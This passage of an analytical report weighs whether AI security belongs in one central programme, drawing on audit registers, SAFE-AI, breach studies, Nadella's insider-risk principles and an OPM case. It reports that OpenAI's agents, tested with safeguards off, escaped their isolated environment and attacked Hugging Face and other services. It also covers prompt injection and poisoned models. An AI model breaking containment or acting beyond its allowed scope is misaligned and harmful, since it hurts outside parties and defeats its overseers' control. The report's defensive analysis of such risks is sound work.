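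Self-assessments and government-led evaluations continue during the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer also wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps for reform.

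The pause matters for retesting because a contractor that assesses itself at Level 2 also does its own second assessment. An accredited outside assessor does this only if the contractor is seeking certification. For now, many contractors must meet a fixed deadline, but no one independent checks that they have met it.

A fixed date stops managers from negotiating a new one each month, but 180 days is much too long to leave unreleased weights exposed and may be too short to replace specialised hardware. An organisation writing its own rules would do better to set a shorter limit for each level of severity and require a senior signature for any exception.

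### One gap under a shared register

The hypothetical company gives its teams 60 days to fix a high-severity finding. On 2 March 2026, the auditor records the finding about the service account in a register shared by all teams, with a deadline of 1 May. The head of infrastructure owns the finding, and the plan lists each team's steps in order.

- **4 March:** The infrastructure team sets up the alert and the download limit. The auditor confirms that both work.
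- **20 March:** The model team moves the released models into a folder of their own.
- **10 April:** The platform team switches the customer application to a new account that can read only that folder.
- **17 April:** The infrastructure team removes the old account's permission, and the head of infrastructure marks the finding as ready for retest.
- **18 April:** A program that produces usage reports stops working, because it was also using the old account. The engineer on duty restores the permission.
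- **21 April:** The auditor tries the old account, and the test file opens. The finding stays open.
- **24 April:** The platform team moves the reporting program to the new account. The infrastructure team disables the old one.
- **27 April:** Neither account can open the test file. The auditor closes the finding after 56 days.

The head of infrastructure gave an honest account on 17 April. The repair had worked, but somebody then undid it for a good reason. Without the retest, the register would have listed the finding as closed while the old account could still read every model.

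### The same gap under separate registers

Now suppose each team keeps its own register, with its own severity scale and deadlines. On 2 March, the auditor sends the finding to all three teams, and each records the part it has to fix.

| Team | Entry in its register | Severity | Deadline | Marked closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Create a folder and a new account for released models only | High | 1 April | 30 March |
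| Model | Move released models into the new folder | Medium | 31 May | 29 May |
| Platform | Switch the application to the new account | Low | 30 June | 30 June |

Every team meets its deadline, and by the end of June each register shows the work as complete. But no entry covers disabling the old account, because each team listed only what it had to build. The infrastructure team switched off the alert on 30 March, when it closed its entry. On 6 July, the auditor repeats the original test and the file opens. The gap has been open for 126 days, the last 98 of them without an alert.

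The platform team caused part of the delay by giving its step a low severity rating. Changing an account in an application is a minor task for that team, and nothing in its register connected the task to unreleased weights. In the shared register, all three steps had the same severity as the gap they were meant to close.

The company could avoid most of this without merging the registers by giving the three entries a common number, appointing one owner for the whole finding and forbidding anyone to close it before the original test passes. A shared register would not help much if nobody owned the finding. The example suggests that a gap crossing several teams needs one record that describes both the danger and each team's task.

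A shared register doesn't require centralised authority. The three teams could choose their own fixes and agree on their own dates, as long as everyone could see them. The main drawback is that a complete list of unrepaired gaps would be very useful to an attacker. The company should restrict who can read the register and test that restriction like any other control.

### Auditors, CISOs and independence

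People who repair a control tend to test the part they changed, so they can easily miss another route to the same weights. They may also have a personal interest in the result. For example, it is unwise to let the head of infrastructure decide which findings are closed if part of that person's bonus depends on closing them on time.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) wants the chief audit executive to report directly to the board, which authorises that person's appointment and removal, and to be able to meet the board without senior management present. The IIA's list of threats to independence includes managers pressing auditors to change their findings, restricting their access to records, or cutting their budget until they can't do the job. A chief audit executive can still report to an executive for administrative purposes, but this creates a conflict if the auditors have to examine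 something that executive runs. For example, a head of audit who reported to the CISO would be badly placed to judge the security programme.

Many CISOs track security findings, which makes sense because they have the technical staff and can press other teams to act. But a CISO may also run the login service, the monitoring system and other controls in which auditors find gaps, and would then be tracking findings about their own work.

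DORA addresses this through the "three lines of defence", a common model in finance. The teams that run systems are the first line, a control function that oversees their risks is the second, and internal audit is the third. Firms must keep these functions suitably separate or use an equivalent model of their own. To decide where a CISO fits, the Austrian financial regulator (FMA) advises firms in its question-and-answer page *DORA* to define the CISO's tasks first and then check whether they match those of the control function. A CISO who sets rules and monitors others could belong to the second line, but one who also runs the firewalls is at least partly in the first.

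A CISO can maintain the register and chase owners who miss deadlines, but only internal audit should be able to close or reopen an audit finding or lower its severity. The auditors also need their own access to the register's history, in case someone edits a date. They should report the closure figures to the board themselves, because the CISO's performance may be judged on those figures.

Internal audit can't retest everything a security team finds, because automated scans at a large company can produce thousands of results a month. The CISO's staff can close most of these, while the auditors test a sample and concentrate on the most serious findings. If a quarter of the sample fails, as in the example of the 28 closures, the board has good reason to doubt the rest.

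Smaller organisations without internal auditors can ask an engineer from another team to repeat the test, which is better than asking the person who made the repair, or pay an outside firm to check the few gaps that could do the most damage. The IIA suggests using an outside provider in a similar case, when the chief audit executive has other duties in an area that needs auditing. That provider should report independently to the board, and if the duties were temporary, an independent third party must keep providing assurance for 12 months after they end. A company that asks its head of audit to run AI security for six months while it looks for a CISO would therefore need outside assurance of that work for 18 months.

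## Whether AI systems need different controls and different people

The auditor in the example needed only a login and a harmless file to find out whether a service account could read unreleased weights. That test would not reveal whether somebody had poisoned the training data for one of those models. If most AI risks are like the misconfigured account, existing security staff can handle them, and it makes sense to keep AI in a single security programme. The case for a separate programme is stronger if many of the risks are like the poisoned data.

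New controls and new experts don't necessarily go together. Checking the data that enters a system is a very old control, but applying it to a model's training data may take an unusual kind of expert.

### SAFE-AI's hundred controls

SAFE-AI, a MITRE framework by Kressel and colleagues, compares attacks on AI with the ordinary controls in NIST's SP 800-53. Many of the attacks come from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks or demonstrated by researchers. The framework divides an AI system into data, model, platform and environment. For each threat, it lists the controls that matter most in each part and describes the risk that would remain with those controls in place.

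They identified 100 controls that AI potentially affects, all of them already in NIST's catalogue. That is less than a tenth of the catalogue, which counts against the idea that AI needs an entirely new set. But organisations apply only some of the catalogue's controls, and the 100 include many of the most common ones, such as access limits, backups and monitoring. AI could therefore affect a much larger share of the controls that a typical organisation uses.

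A count of controls is also no measure of how well they work. The remaining risks vary a great deal:

| Threat | Some of the controls listed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the power supply | Emergency power | Little, with proper planning |
| Destruction or corruption of a model | Access enforcement, least privilege | Insiders, and tampering that nobody notices |
| Poisoned data | Input validation, system monitoring | The data used as a standard of comparison may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
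| Malicious prompts | Input validation, protection against overload | Unknown flaws in the model's logic, even if staff check inputs carefully |
| Poisoned model | Supply chain controls | Attacks that escape even vigilant monitoring and testing |

A facilities manager can arrange emergency power, and an ordinary security team can restrict who may delete a model. Some input validation is also routine, such as checking that a date on a web form contains no letters. But validating a training set of a billion documents requires someone who knows how models learn, because they have to decide what a suspicious document looks like.

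SAFE-AI adds questions for assessors more than it adds controls. Kressel and colleagues supply interview questions for each control, grouped by part of the system, because the same control often needs different guidance in different parts. For example, an assessor checking least privilege might ask the infrastructure team who can log in to the training cluster and the data team who can add records to a dataset.

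These additions affect three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. The other steps stay largely the same, as do the requirements for assessment reports and remediation plans. Kressel and colleagues expect assessors to remain productive "within familiar processes".

They do want different people to take part. They warn that assessors who base their criteria on conventional systems may fail to address important AI threats, and they advise organisations to identify AI experts who can help manage these risks. The experts would join the existing process, so this is not an argument for a second programme.

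SAFE-AI also complicates the claim that a single programme saves work through inherited controls. The owner of a system that uses an AI service typically shares responsibility for each control with the service's provider rather than inheriting it whole, so somebody has to work out where the provider's responsibility ends for each one. For example, a chatbot's provider may encrypt its own servers, but the company renting the chatbot decides which documents it can read.

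The mapping is based on expert judgement from April 2025 and mainly concerns adversaries. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that accidents can have similar consequences, but an agent that does damage without an attacker doesn't fit easily into a list of attacks.

### What IBM found in 602 breached organisations

Breach data provides a rough check on whether attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses or new ones. IBM, which sells security products, publishes an annual study of data breaches. For the latest edition, published in July (IBM, 2026), the research firm Ponemon Institute collected data from 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications.

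The two most common causes of these AI breaches were the familiar problems of compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services. Each accounted for 27%. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article on the same study, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. IBM concludes that many of the breaches came from structural weaknesses in the organisations' systems, not from flaws in a specific model. The rates were similar for open-source models and those from outside vendors.

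According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), access controls for AI systems include multifactor authentication and role-based access, which gives people only the permissions their job requires. Most security teams already know how to apply both. If most AI breaches happen because these controls are missing, an organisation can prevent many breaches by extending its existing security programme to its AI systems.

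IBM provides a partial comparison for the 92%, reporting that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe reports that 21%, or about 126 organisations, had an AI-related breach. If the 92% and 40% figures measure the same thing, about ten of those 126 organisations (8%) had access controls, compared with about 231 of the other 476 (49%).

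That would be a very large difference, but the two questions may not match, because one is about "proper" controls. Managers whose AI has just been breached may also be more willing to admit that their controls were inadequate. And a missing control may not have caused the breach. Multifactor authentication, for example, would not stop a prompt injection in a document that an authorised employee asks a chatbot to summarise.

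The two leading causes also don't show whether AI systems need different controls and different people, because together they account for at most 54% of the AI incidents, and less if some organisations reported both. The most expensive incidents were attacks on models themselves. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from a model's answers, cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million. But Emerging Europe points out that some other new kinds of attack on models cost less than cloud misconfigurations, which averaged $5.25 million.

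Emerging Europe lists further limits from the study's methodology section. The researchers chose organisations by judgement, so it is impossible to calculate a margin of error. They believe their selection leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. The answers about governance are self-reported, and the researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show how many others avoided one because of good controls.

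The previous edition had similar results. IBM (2025) found that 13% of 600 organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The two editions used different samples, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that a large majority of victims in both years had neglected a basic precaution.

IBM also asked for the first time whether organisations coordinated their AI governance and security teams, and only 19% reported doing so. Emerging Europe cautions that the rest did not necessarily keep the two teams apart, because respondents could choose several answers. The figure gives no reason to expect separate programmes to coordinate on their own.

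### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026).

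OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability in a test environment isolated from the internet and from its other internal systems. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents attacked its internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that they also gained access to four other public services.

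No internal arrangement could have given OpenAI's security staff authority over Hugging Face. But the scope of a programme matters greatly inside a company that runs such tests. A programme that only protected weights from theft might not cover a test environment, because the danger there comes from what the model does. A conventional programme might concentrate on offices and customer services and leave research systems to the researchers. To prevent an incident like this one, a programme has to cover every place where a capable model runs, and its staff need to know whom to call at other companies.

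OpenAI says the guardrails in its production systems would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable control but wasn't using it where the agents were running. It had also disabled certain safeguards during the tests so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. That is a reasonable aim for an evaluation team, but disabling safeguards puts other teams' systems at risk. The decision to disable them should therefore belong to someone responsible for both the tests and the systems the models might reach.

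OpenAI's plan needs both security staff and AI researchers. A conventional security team could do much of the work to protect the research network, automate security tests and improve alerts. AI researchers would have to lead the work to monitor the models' written reasoning and change how OpenAI trains them. OpenAI is also centralising its incident response, which suggests it found its previous process too dispersed. It is too early to say whether the change will help.

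IBM's data ends in February 2026, so it doesn't include this incident. A company that relies only on past breaches to decide which specialists it needs could easily underestimate the risk from its own agents.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history and attributes it to North Koreans. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Vibe coding means getting AI to write software from instructions in ordinary language.

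The AI tool involved in the Binance hack belonged to Binance itself. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, a conventional security programme could have stopped the theft at several points. Security teams dealt with impostors and patient, well-funded thieves long before companies had AI tools. An organisation that put all its effort into AI-specific defences could still be vulnerable to most of the same scheme.

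But we can't tell from the number of familiar steps how much each one mattered. If the thieves couldn't have reached the money without the AI tool, blocking their use of it would have been enough to stop the theft. If the tool had more access than it needed, ordinary access limits might have blocked them. If it needed all its access, the company would have had to detect the misuse, which is harder and may require people who know how the tool normally behaves.

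The case gives little support for a separate AI security programme. Somebody needed to connect the sham interviews with the route the tool opened. An AI security team that watched only the tool could have missed the interviews, and a general security team that didn't know about the tool could have missed the route. A separate programme could share its warnings with the security department, but any delay would help the thieves.

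### Nadella's proposal to treat models as insiders

Less than three weeks before the theft, Microsoft's chief executive proposed that companies treat advanced models as insider risks, to limit the damage if an AI system is hijacked or makes a mistake. Nadella (2026) made the proposal in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, a post on X. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes "or be compromised", and does not assume that the models are malicious.

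Companies already manage this risk with employees by establishing who they are, limiting what they can do and logging their activity. Nadella wants similar limits on models, enforced from outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, which holds that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. His post ends with seven principles:

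1. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should be responsible for checking its own work.
2. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read.
3. Companies should continuously test the whole system, including how it behaves during failures and attacks.
4. Organisations should decide for themselves what a model can reach and do.
5. No single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about that behaviour.
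6. An authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.
7. After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected and share what they have learned with the industry.

Nadella doesn't specify which department should do all this, but his principles favour a single security programme over a separate one for AI, because an existing programme already manages identities, permissions and logs.

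The principles are hard to reconcile with fully delegating security to product teams. A product team that runs a model, sets its permissions and reviews its logs is checking its own work, much like an engineer who retests their own repair. Nadella's rules separate the model from its controls and don't call for separate teams, but a team under pressure to launch has a reason to loosen those controls.

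A hybrid could work well. The centre would run the login service, keep the logs and be able to stop any model, while each division would decide, within central limits, what data its models needed. This is close to how Microsoft already divides authority, so Nadella's view isn't independent evidence in its favour. Microsoft may also gain commercially if others adopt his approach, since it announced new controls for the "agentic insider" nine days after his post (Riley, 2026, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*).

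The comparison with employees also has limits. A manager can interview an employee, check references and threaten dismissal. A model may run as thousands of copies at once, and they may all make the same mistake. Nadella himself says that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to specific training data or weights. He calls it "non-negotiable" that people can read a model's reasoning, but concedes that this reasoning isn't dependable evidence. Ordinary logging can record what an agent did, but it may take a specialist to tell whether the record shows an attack, a mistake or normal work.

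Containment can also fail. OpenAI had isolated its models before the July tests, but they still got out. Nadella expects more advanced models to need more advanced containment, so a company has to retest its isolated environments as its models improve, with help from people who know what those models can do.

### Where specialists are needed

Ordinary controls cover stolen credentials, excessive permissions, badly configured cloud services, unpatched software and much of the risk that someone will copy a model from storage. A security team can deal with these once it knows where the organisation's AI is and what it connects to. Ordinary controls also limit the harm from attacks that nobody can reliably prevent. For example, someone may trick the insurance company's claims assistant with a prompt injection, but the assistant still can't pay out more than its account allows.

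Security programmes need specialists for work that depends on how a model behaves, such as looking for signs of poisoned training data, testing whether a model reveals sensitive records, and judging whether an agent's strange behaviour is dangerous. Developers also need specialists to contain models that are good at hacking. When a serious weakness in a model has no known fix, the executive who decides whether to accept the risk needs someone who can explain how likely an attack is and what it could do.

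An insurance company with one chatbot might manage with a trained member of its security team and an outside tester. A developer that gives hacking tests to its most capable models needs a substantial group of specialists with the authority to stop a test. Both can place these people inside their general security programmes. In both the OpenAI and Binance incidents, the AI was only part of what defenders had to watch, so specialists working in isolation would have been at a disadvantage.

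The most important missing evidence is how many weaknesses conventional assessors overlook. Researchers could measure this by planting 20 weaknesses in a test system, ten ordinary and ten specific to AI, and asking several teams to find them. Some teams would use their usual methods, some would add SAFE-AI's questions, and others would include an AI expert. If the teams using the questions found nearly as many weaknesses as the teams with an expert, most organisations could train their existing staff. Otherwise, they would have to hire specialists or pay for outside help.

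Better breach data would also help. A study could compare how common each control was in organisations with and without breaches. It should also record every important step in an attack and whether that step depended on AI. Otherwise, researchers might count a theft like Binance's as an AI breach or an ordinary one depending on which step the victim reported.

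## Whether central control reduces breaches

Most research on whether central control prevents breaches concerns ordinary IT, not AI. It covers universities, hospital groups, companies and US government agencies, and on balance it favours central control. However, few of the researchers directly measured who can set a security rule or accept a risk. Most used rough proxies: who makes IT decisions, how many suppliers a company buys software from, or where an agency's staff work.

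### A study of 504 universities

Universities are good subjects for this research because they organise IT in very different ways and suffer many breaches. *IT Centralization Patterns and CIO Reporting*, from EDUCAUSE, an American association for IT in higher education, describes a spectrum from universities where the most senior IT officer manages all IT to those where departments control their own. According to Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), higher education accounted for 16.8% of data breaches from 2005 to 2015, more than any other sector except healthcare.

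Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, examined 504 US universities over four years and found that those with more centralised IT decision-making had fewer breaches. The sample has 1,278 observations, each covering one university in one year, so the average university appears in two or three of the four years. Because only one observation includes two breaches, the study in effect shows how likely a university was to have a breach in a given year.

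The finding doesn't seem to depend on a particular statistical method, since other models gave similar results. It also held when the researchers removed 23 observations with unusually low figures for student numbers, IT funding or data centres.

The link between central control and fewer breaches was strongest at universities with a wide variety of computing systems, at public universities, and at those that do a lot of research. Faculties at a research university may have good reasons to buy unusual equipment and run it themselves, so staff may most resent central control at the universities where it seems most useful.

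### Specialists and shared lessons

Liu and colleagues suggest that a central office can afford specialists that a single department can't. A faculty with three IT staff is unlikely to employ a full-time security specialist, but an office serving ten such faculties could employ several. Their skills matter more when the university has many kinds of system to defend, which would explain why the effect is stronger where computing is varied.

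A central office can also spread lessons. Huang told Maryland Smith Research that once someone identifies a weakness, a central body can quickly send alerts and deploy countermeasures throughout the organisation. If the chemistry department finds intruders exploiting a fault in its file server, the history department can fix the same fault in its own server before anyone attacks it.

These explanations have different implications for who should be in charge. Departments can share a specialist without giving up any authority, but a central office that deploys countermeasures needs the power to change the departments' machines. In an earlier version of the research, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Liu, Huang and Lucas (2017) found that universities that outsourced their information security were less likely to suffer a breach, after correcting for how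 they differ from other universities. This gives some support to the idea that skill matters by itself, because an outside firm supplies expertise while the university normally still decides which risks to accept.

### What the university study can't settle

Universities were not randomly assigned to centralise their IT. A university with capable leaders and plenty of money might both centralise its IT and take security seriously, and its attention to security could explain why it had fewer breaches. Liu and colleagues did guard against one common mistake. A university may spend heavily on security just after a breach, so comparing spending and breaches in the same year could wrongly suggest that the spending caused the breach.

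Public records also omit breaches that nobody noticed or reported. A central office with good monitoring probably detects more intrusions than a part-time administrator in a small department, so the study would understate the benefit of central control. But a central office might also be better at judging which incidents it has to disclose, which would make centralised universities look safer than they are.

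The study is also about IT decisions in general, not only those about security. A university could buy every computer through one office and still let each laboratory decide who may read its research data. Even a perfect study of university IT would not show whether a central office can recognise a poisoned training set. The study therefore supports central control of an AI system's servers, accounts and networks more strongly than central control of its training data and models.

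### Hospital groups

Later research on hospitals comes closer to measuring who holds authority. Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* describes a study by Hüseyin Tanriverdi, Juhee Kwon and Ghiyoung Im of 445 US hospital groups from 2009 to 2017. Groups that left strategic decisions to their member hospitals were more vulnerable to breaches than those that made them centrally.

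Many of these groups had grown through mergers and never standardised their technology or ways of working. Tanriverdi calls a group "complicated" if its many parts share information in structured ways, and "complex" if they share it in unstructured ways. The most complex groups, in which hospitals referred patients to each other for the widest range of services, were 29% more likely than average to have a breach. Each improvised transfer of records is another chance for an attacker to intercept data or for an employee to make a mistake.

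The researchers propose a common data platform for the whole group, such as a central data warehouse. It converts records into common formats, controls how they move and applies the same security settings to all of them. They estimate that such platforms could reduce breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated groups, so most groups would gain less. An earlier version of the study, *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im, 2020), also found support for using the same data security products in every member hospital.

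An AI developer whose teams copy datasets to each other through private folders has much the same problem as a hospital group after a merger. Sending training data through a common route would let the developer check it in one place. Research teams could still choose which data to use.

### Companies with fewer software suppliers

Centralised IT departments often buy the same software for everyone, which may be one reason they have fewer breaches. Chu and Cavusoglu, in *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, tested this on 1,783 large US companies between 2007 and 2017. They looked at common business software for accounting, human resources, customer relations and supply chains.

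Some argue that a company with fewer suppliers can maintain its software more easily. SAP, for example, publishes security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, while Oracle announces most of its fixes four times a year. A company that uses both has to follow two schedules and check that a fix for one product doesn't disrupt the other.

The results are less convincing than the argument. In a direct comparison, companies with fewer suppliers had fewer breaches caused by employees, trusted partners or the company itself, but not clearly fewer breaches overall. Chu and Cavusoglu suspected that some unmeasured factor influenced both a company's choice of suppliers and its breaches. They therefore predicted each company's choice from the choices of other companies in its industry, assuming that a competitor's choice of supplier doesn't directly affect anyone else's security.

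With this adjustment, companies with fewer suppliers had fewer breaches of every kind studied. But the method works well only if competitors' choices are a good predictor, and they scored 6.22 on the usual test of strength, where researchers commonly look for at least 10. The study is therefore only slight evidence that standardisation prevents breaches.

### Why dispersed agencies reported fewer incidents

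The main contrary evidence is *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017), which covers 24 agencies in the fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Agencies had fewer security incidents if their staff worked in many places or their budgets covered many functions.

Pang and Tanriverdi measured how widely an agency's staff were spread by squaring each state's share of the staff, adding the squares and subtracting the total from one. An agency with everyone in Washington scores 0, and one with its staff divided equally among ten states scores 1 − (10 × 0.1²), or 0.9.

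They explain the result by the economics of crime. A rational attacker weighs the likely gain against the effort and the risk of punishment. One successful attack can yield a large gain if an agency keeps its valuable data in one place, while a thief who has to break into offices in ten states must do more work and has more chances of getting caught.

The result is open to doubt. Taken literally, the estimate implies that an agency scoring 0.9 would have less than 1% as many incidents as an otherwise identical agency scoring 0.4, which isn't plausible. The estimate also depends on very small changes, because the model compares each agency with itself in other years and agencies rarely move many staff within four years.

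The economic explanation also fits only part of the data. The link between dispersal and fewer incidents was strongest for phishing and similar tricks, as one might expect if attackers choose their targets. But about 30% of the incidents at an average agency involved paper records or other printed material, and for these the link was stronger than for malicious software. Attackers' preferences can't explain why a dispersed agency would mislay fewer documents. Perhaps its field offices reported fewer of their mistakes to headquarters. Attacks that overload a website, however, were more common at dispersed agencies. The main result also did not appear in a second set of data, on publicly reported breaches of personal information.

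If the result is right, it supports spreading out valuable data, which a centralised programme can also do, rather than giving local offices more authority. An agency's geographic spread doesn't determine who sets its security rules. One with staff in 50 states can still have a single CISO who sets every rule. Tanriverdi's two studies are therefore compatible, since a hospital group could make its strategic decisions centrally without keeping all its records in one place.

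Pang and Tanriverdi also found that when the share of an agency's IT spending that went to new systems rose by one percentage point, the agency had about 5% fewer incidents. Good governance, as scored by the agency's own auditors, reduced the harm from old systems for some types of incident. A reorganisation that leaves old systems in place may therefore achieve less than its supporters hope.

### The Office of Personnel Management

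The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, had old systems and scattered authority, and auditors criticised both. In June 2015, OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen personal records. The theft affected more than 22 million people.

That month, OPM's assistant inspector general for audits described the agency's record to Congress in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (Esser, 2015). He said the annual FISMA audit had reported a material weakness, the most serious class of deficiency, in 2007 because OPM lacked security policies and procedures. In 2009 the auditors widened the finding to include the lack of a central management structure to implement and enforce them.

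Each of OPM's programme offices ran its own systems and had its own security officer. These officers often had no background in IT security and also had another full-time job. OPM had never clearly defined which security duties belonged to the programme offices and which to the chief information officer (CIO). As a result, many controls were missing or untested, and the agency failed various federal security measures year after year.

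In August 2012, OPM's director ordered the programme offices to hand over these duties to a team of security professionals under the CIO. Two years later, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), only four of these professionals were in place. They looked after 17 systems, and many other systems had no one assigned to them. The auditors thought the four were doing the job well, and OPM had approved funds for ten more. The auditors downgraded the finding to a significant deficiency, which is less serious, mainly because of what OPM planned to do. They warned that they would restore the old rating if OPM failed to follow through.

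Meanwhile, the auditors were also checking whether OPM's systems had a valid authorisation to operate. The two findings moved in opposite directions:

| Fiscal year | Central security management | System authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Material weakness | Material weakness, because of incomplete and poor-quality files |
| 2011 | Material weakness | Significant deficiency |
| 2012 | Material weakness; the director orders centralisation | Finding removed |
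| 2014 | Significant deficiency | Material weakness; 11 of 47 major systems have no valid authorisation |
| 2015 | Finding closed | Material weakness; up to 23 systems affected |

Authorisation at OPM improved from 2010 to 2012, while the programme offices still managed their own security. The CIO's office had published better procedures and templates and assigned staff to oversee the offices' work. This partly centralised arrangement did better on authorisation than the more centralised one that followed. One agency's experience over a few years can't show that the structure was the cause, but it is some evidence that OPM could improve without first centralising everything.

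### No consequences for system owners

OPM's systems needed a new authorisation every three years. In 2014, 21 were due and OPM missed the deadline for 11 of them. Two of those 11 belonged to the office that handled background investigations for security clearances.

Esser told Congress that a core cause was the lack of consequences for system owners. His office had recommended including security compliance in the performance standards of every owner of a major system. It had also asked OPM's director to consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid authorisation, but OPM kept all of them running. The programme offices still had to arrange and pay for authorisation, so centralisation had given the CIO more responsibility without giving the owners much reason to cooperate.

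The centre did no better with its own systems. Five of the 11 systems belonged to the CIO's office, more than to any other part of the agency, and the auditors co-owned another, which tracked audit recommendations. So local managers who didn't understand security were not solely to blame for the missed deadlines.

OPM's equipment was much harder to centralise than its staff. Programme offices had bought and configured their own systems, which were spread over six data centres. The CIO's office had no accurate list of the servers and databases on the network. It bought a tool to piece together signs of an attack from many devices, but in 2014 the tool received data from only 80% of the major systems. Some vulnerability scans failed because the scanner had the wrong login details, and nobody scanned some servers at all.

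These weaknesses made a breach more likely, but they don't prove that decentralised management caused the one in 2015. The auditors' next report, *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (OPM Office of the Inspector General, 2015), describes an advanced attack that might have been impossible to prevent even in the most advanced network. According to Pang and Tanriverdi, a congressional investigation found that a personnel database ran on a 30-year-old mainframe too obsolete to encrypt the records. A central security team could have pressed for a replacement, but replacing the mainframe would have taken money and several years.

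### One memo for every system

By November 2015 OPM had filled the new security posts, and the auditors closed the finding on central management, six years after they first raised the problem and three years after the director's order. They called the reorganisation only a first step.

The agency's record on authorisation had worsened further. In April 2015, the CIO extended every authorisation that had expired or was due to expire by September 2016. OPM was moving its systems to new infrastructure, and each would need a new authorisation after the move, so the CIO saw little point in assessing them twice.

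The auditors disagreed strongly. The move was at least five years from completion, long enough for every system to go through nearly two authorisation cycles. The CIO's office called the extension a risk-based decision. The auditors replied that it couldn't be one, because nobody had assessed the systems' risks. If the extension continued, up to 23 systems would go without a thorough assessment.

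Under the old arrangement, a careless programme office could neglect only its own systems. Once authority was centralised, the CIO was able to postpone assessments across the whole agency with a single memo. The auditors could criticise this decision but not reverse it. An organisation that centralises security authority therefore needs someone outside the security office who can overrule that office, at least when it wants to exempt many systems from testing.

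### When the centre fails

Shared equipment carries a similar risk, because common controls save work only if somebody assesses them. Two of the systems without authorisation at OPM were support systems that belonged to the CIO's office, and more than 65% of the systems the agency ran itself depended on one or the other.

A stolen Microsoft signing key exposed a similar weakness in 2023. Pang and Tanriverdi favour integration, but they cite work by Baskerville and colleagues which found that integrating IT systems reduces the number of vulnerable points while increasing the potential impact of a breach. They also accept that an attacker who compromised a cloud provider could expose all of a customer's information, though they consider this unlikely.

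In May 2024, a ransomware attack disrupted clinical operations for nearly a month at Ascension, a healthcare provider with 140 hospitals. According to Texas McCombs, investigators traced the attack to an infected computer used by one employee. The attack shows how far damage can spread through connected systems, but it isn't evidence about central authority. A group can have one set of security rules for all its hospitals and still separate their networks, so that an infection in one doesn't reach the rest.

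Studies that count breaches can miss the danger that centralising data makes each breach larger. Suppose a company has ten divisions, each with 100,000 customer records and a 5% chance of a breach in any year. On average, the company has a breach every two years and loses 50,000 records a year. It then moves all one million records into a single, better-protected database with a 10% chance of a breach in any year. The number of breaches falls by 80%, to one every ten years, but each one exposes every record, so the average loss doubles to 100,000 records a year.

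The figures are invented, and a very well-protected database could reduce both numbers. But the studies of universities, hospitals, companies and agencies all measure how often breaches happen or how likely they are. The theft of 22 million people's records from OPM and the loss of a laptop each add one to a simple count of incidents. The studies can therefore support the claim that central control makes breaches less frequent without showing that it reduces the total harm.

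Central decisions about AI could spread a mistake across an organisation. Srinivas and Zhang (2026), in *How Human-AI Decision Rights Shape Cybersecurity*, found that organisations had a higher risk of data breaches if they let AI act autonomously, and a lower risk if they used it to advise people. Both effects grew as organisations used AI more deeply, and stronger AI governance did not offset the risk from autonomous AI. If that is right, a central office that approves autonomous agents for every division could raise the risk in all of them, even with careful rules. The office could limit the damage by trying the agents in one division first, with accounts that can't access the other divisions' systems.

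An AI developer faces a similar choice about its model weights. One store is easier to guard than ten, but if all the weights are in one place, an account with too much access can read every model, as in the example of the customer application. The developer could have one security team and one set of rules but divide the weights among several stores, each with its own accounts and encryption keys. This would cost more to run, and it would add little protection if a single administrator could open every store.

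## Whether known gaps get fixed

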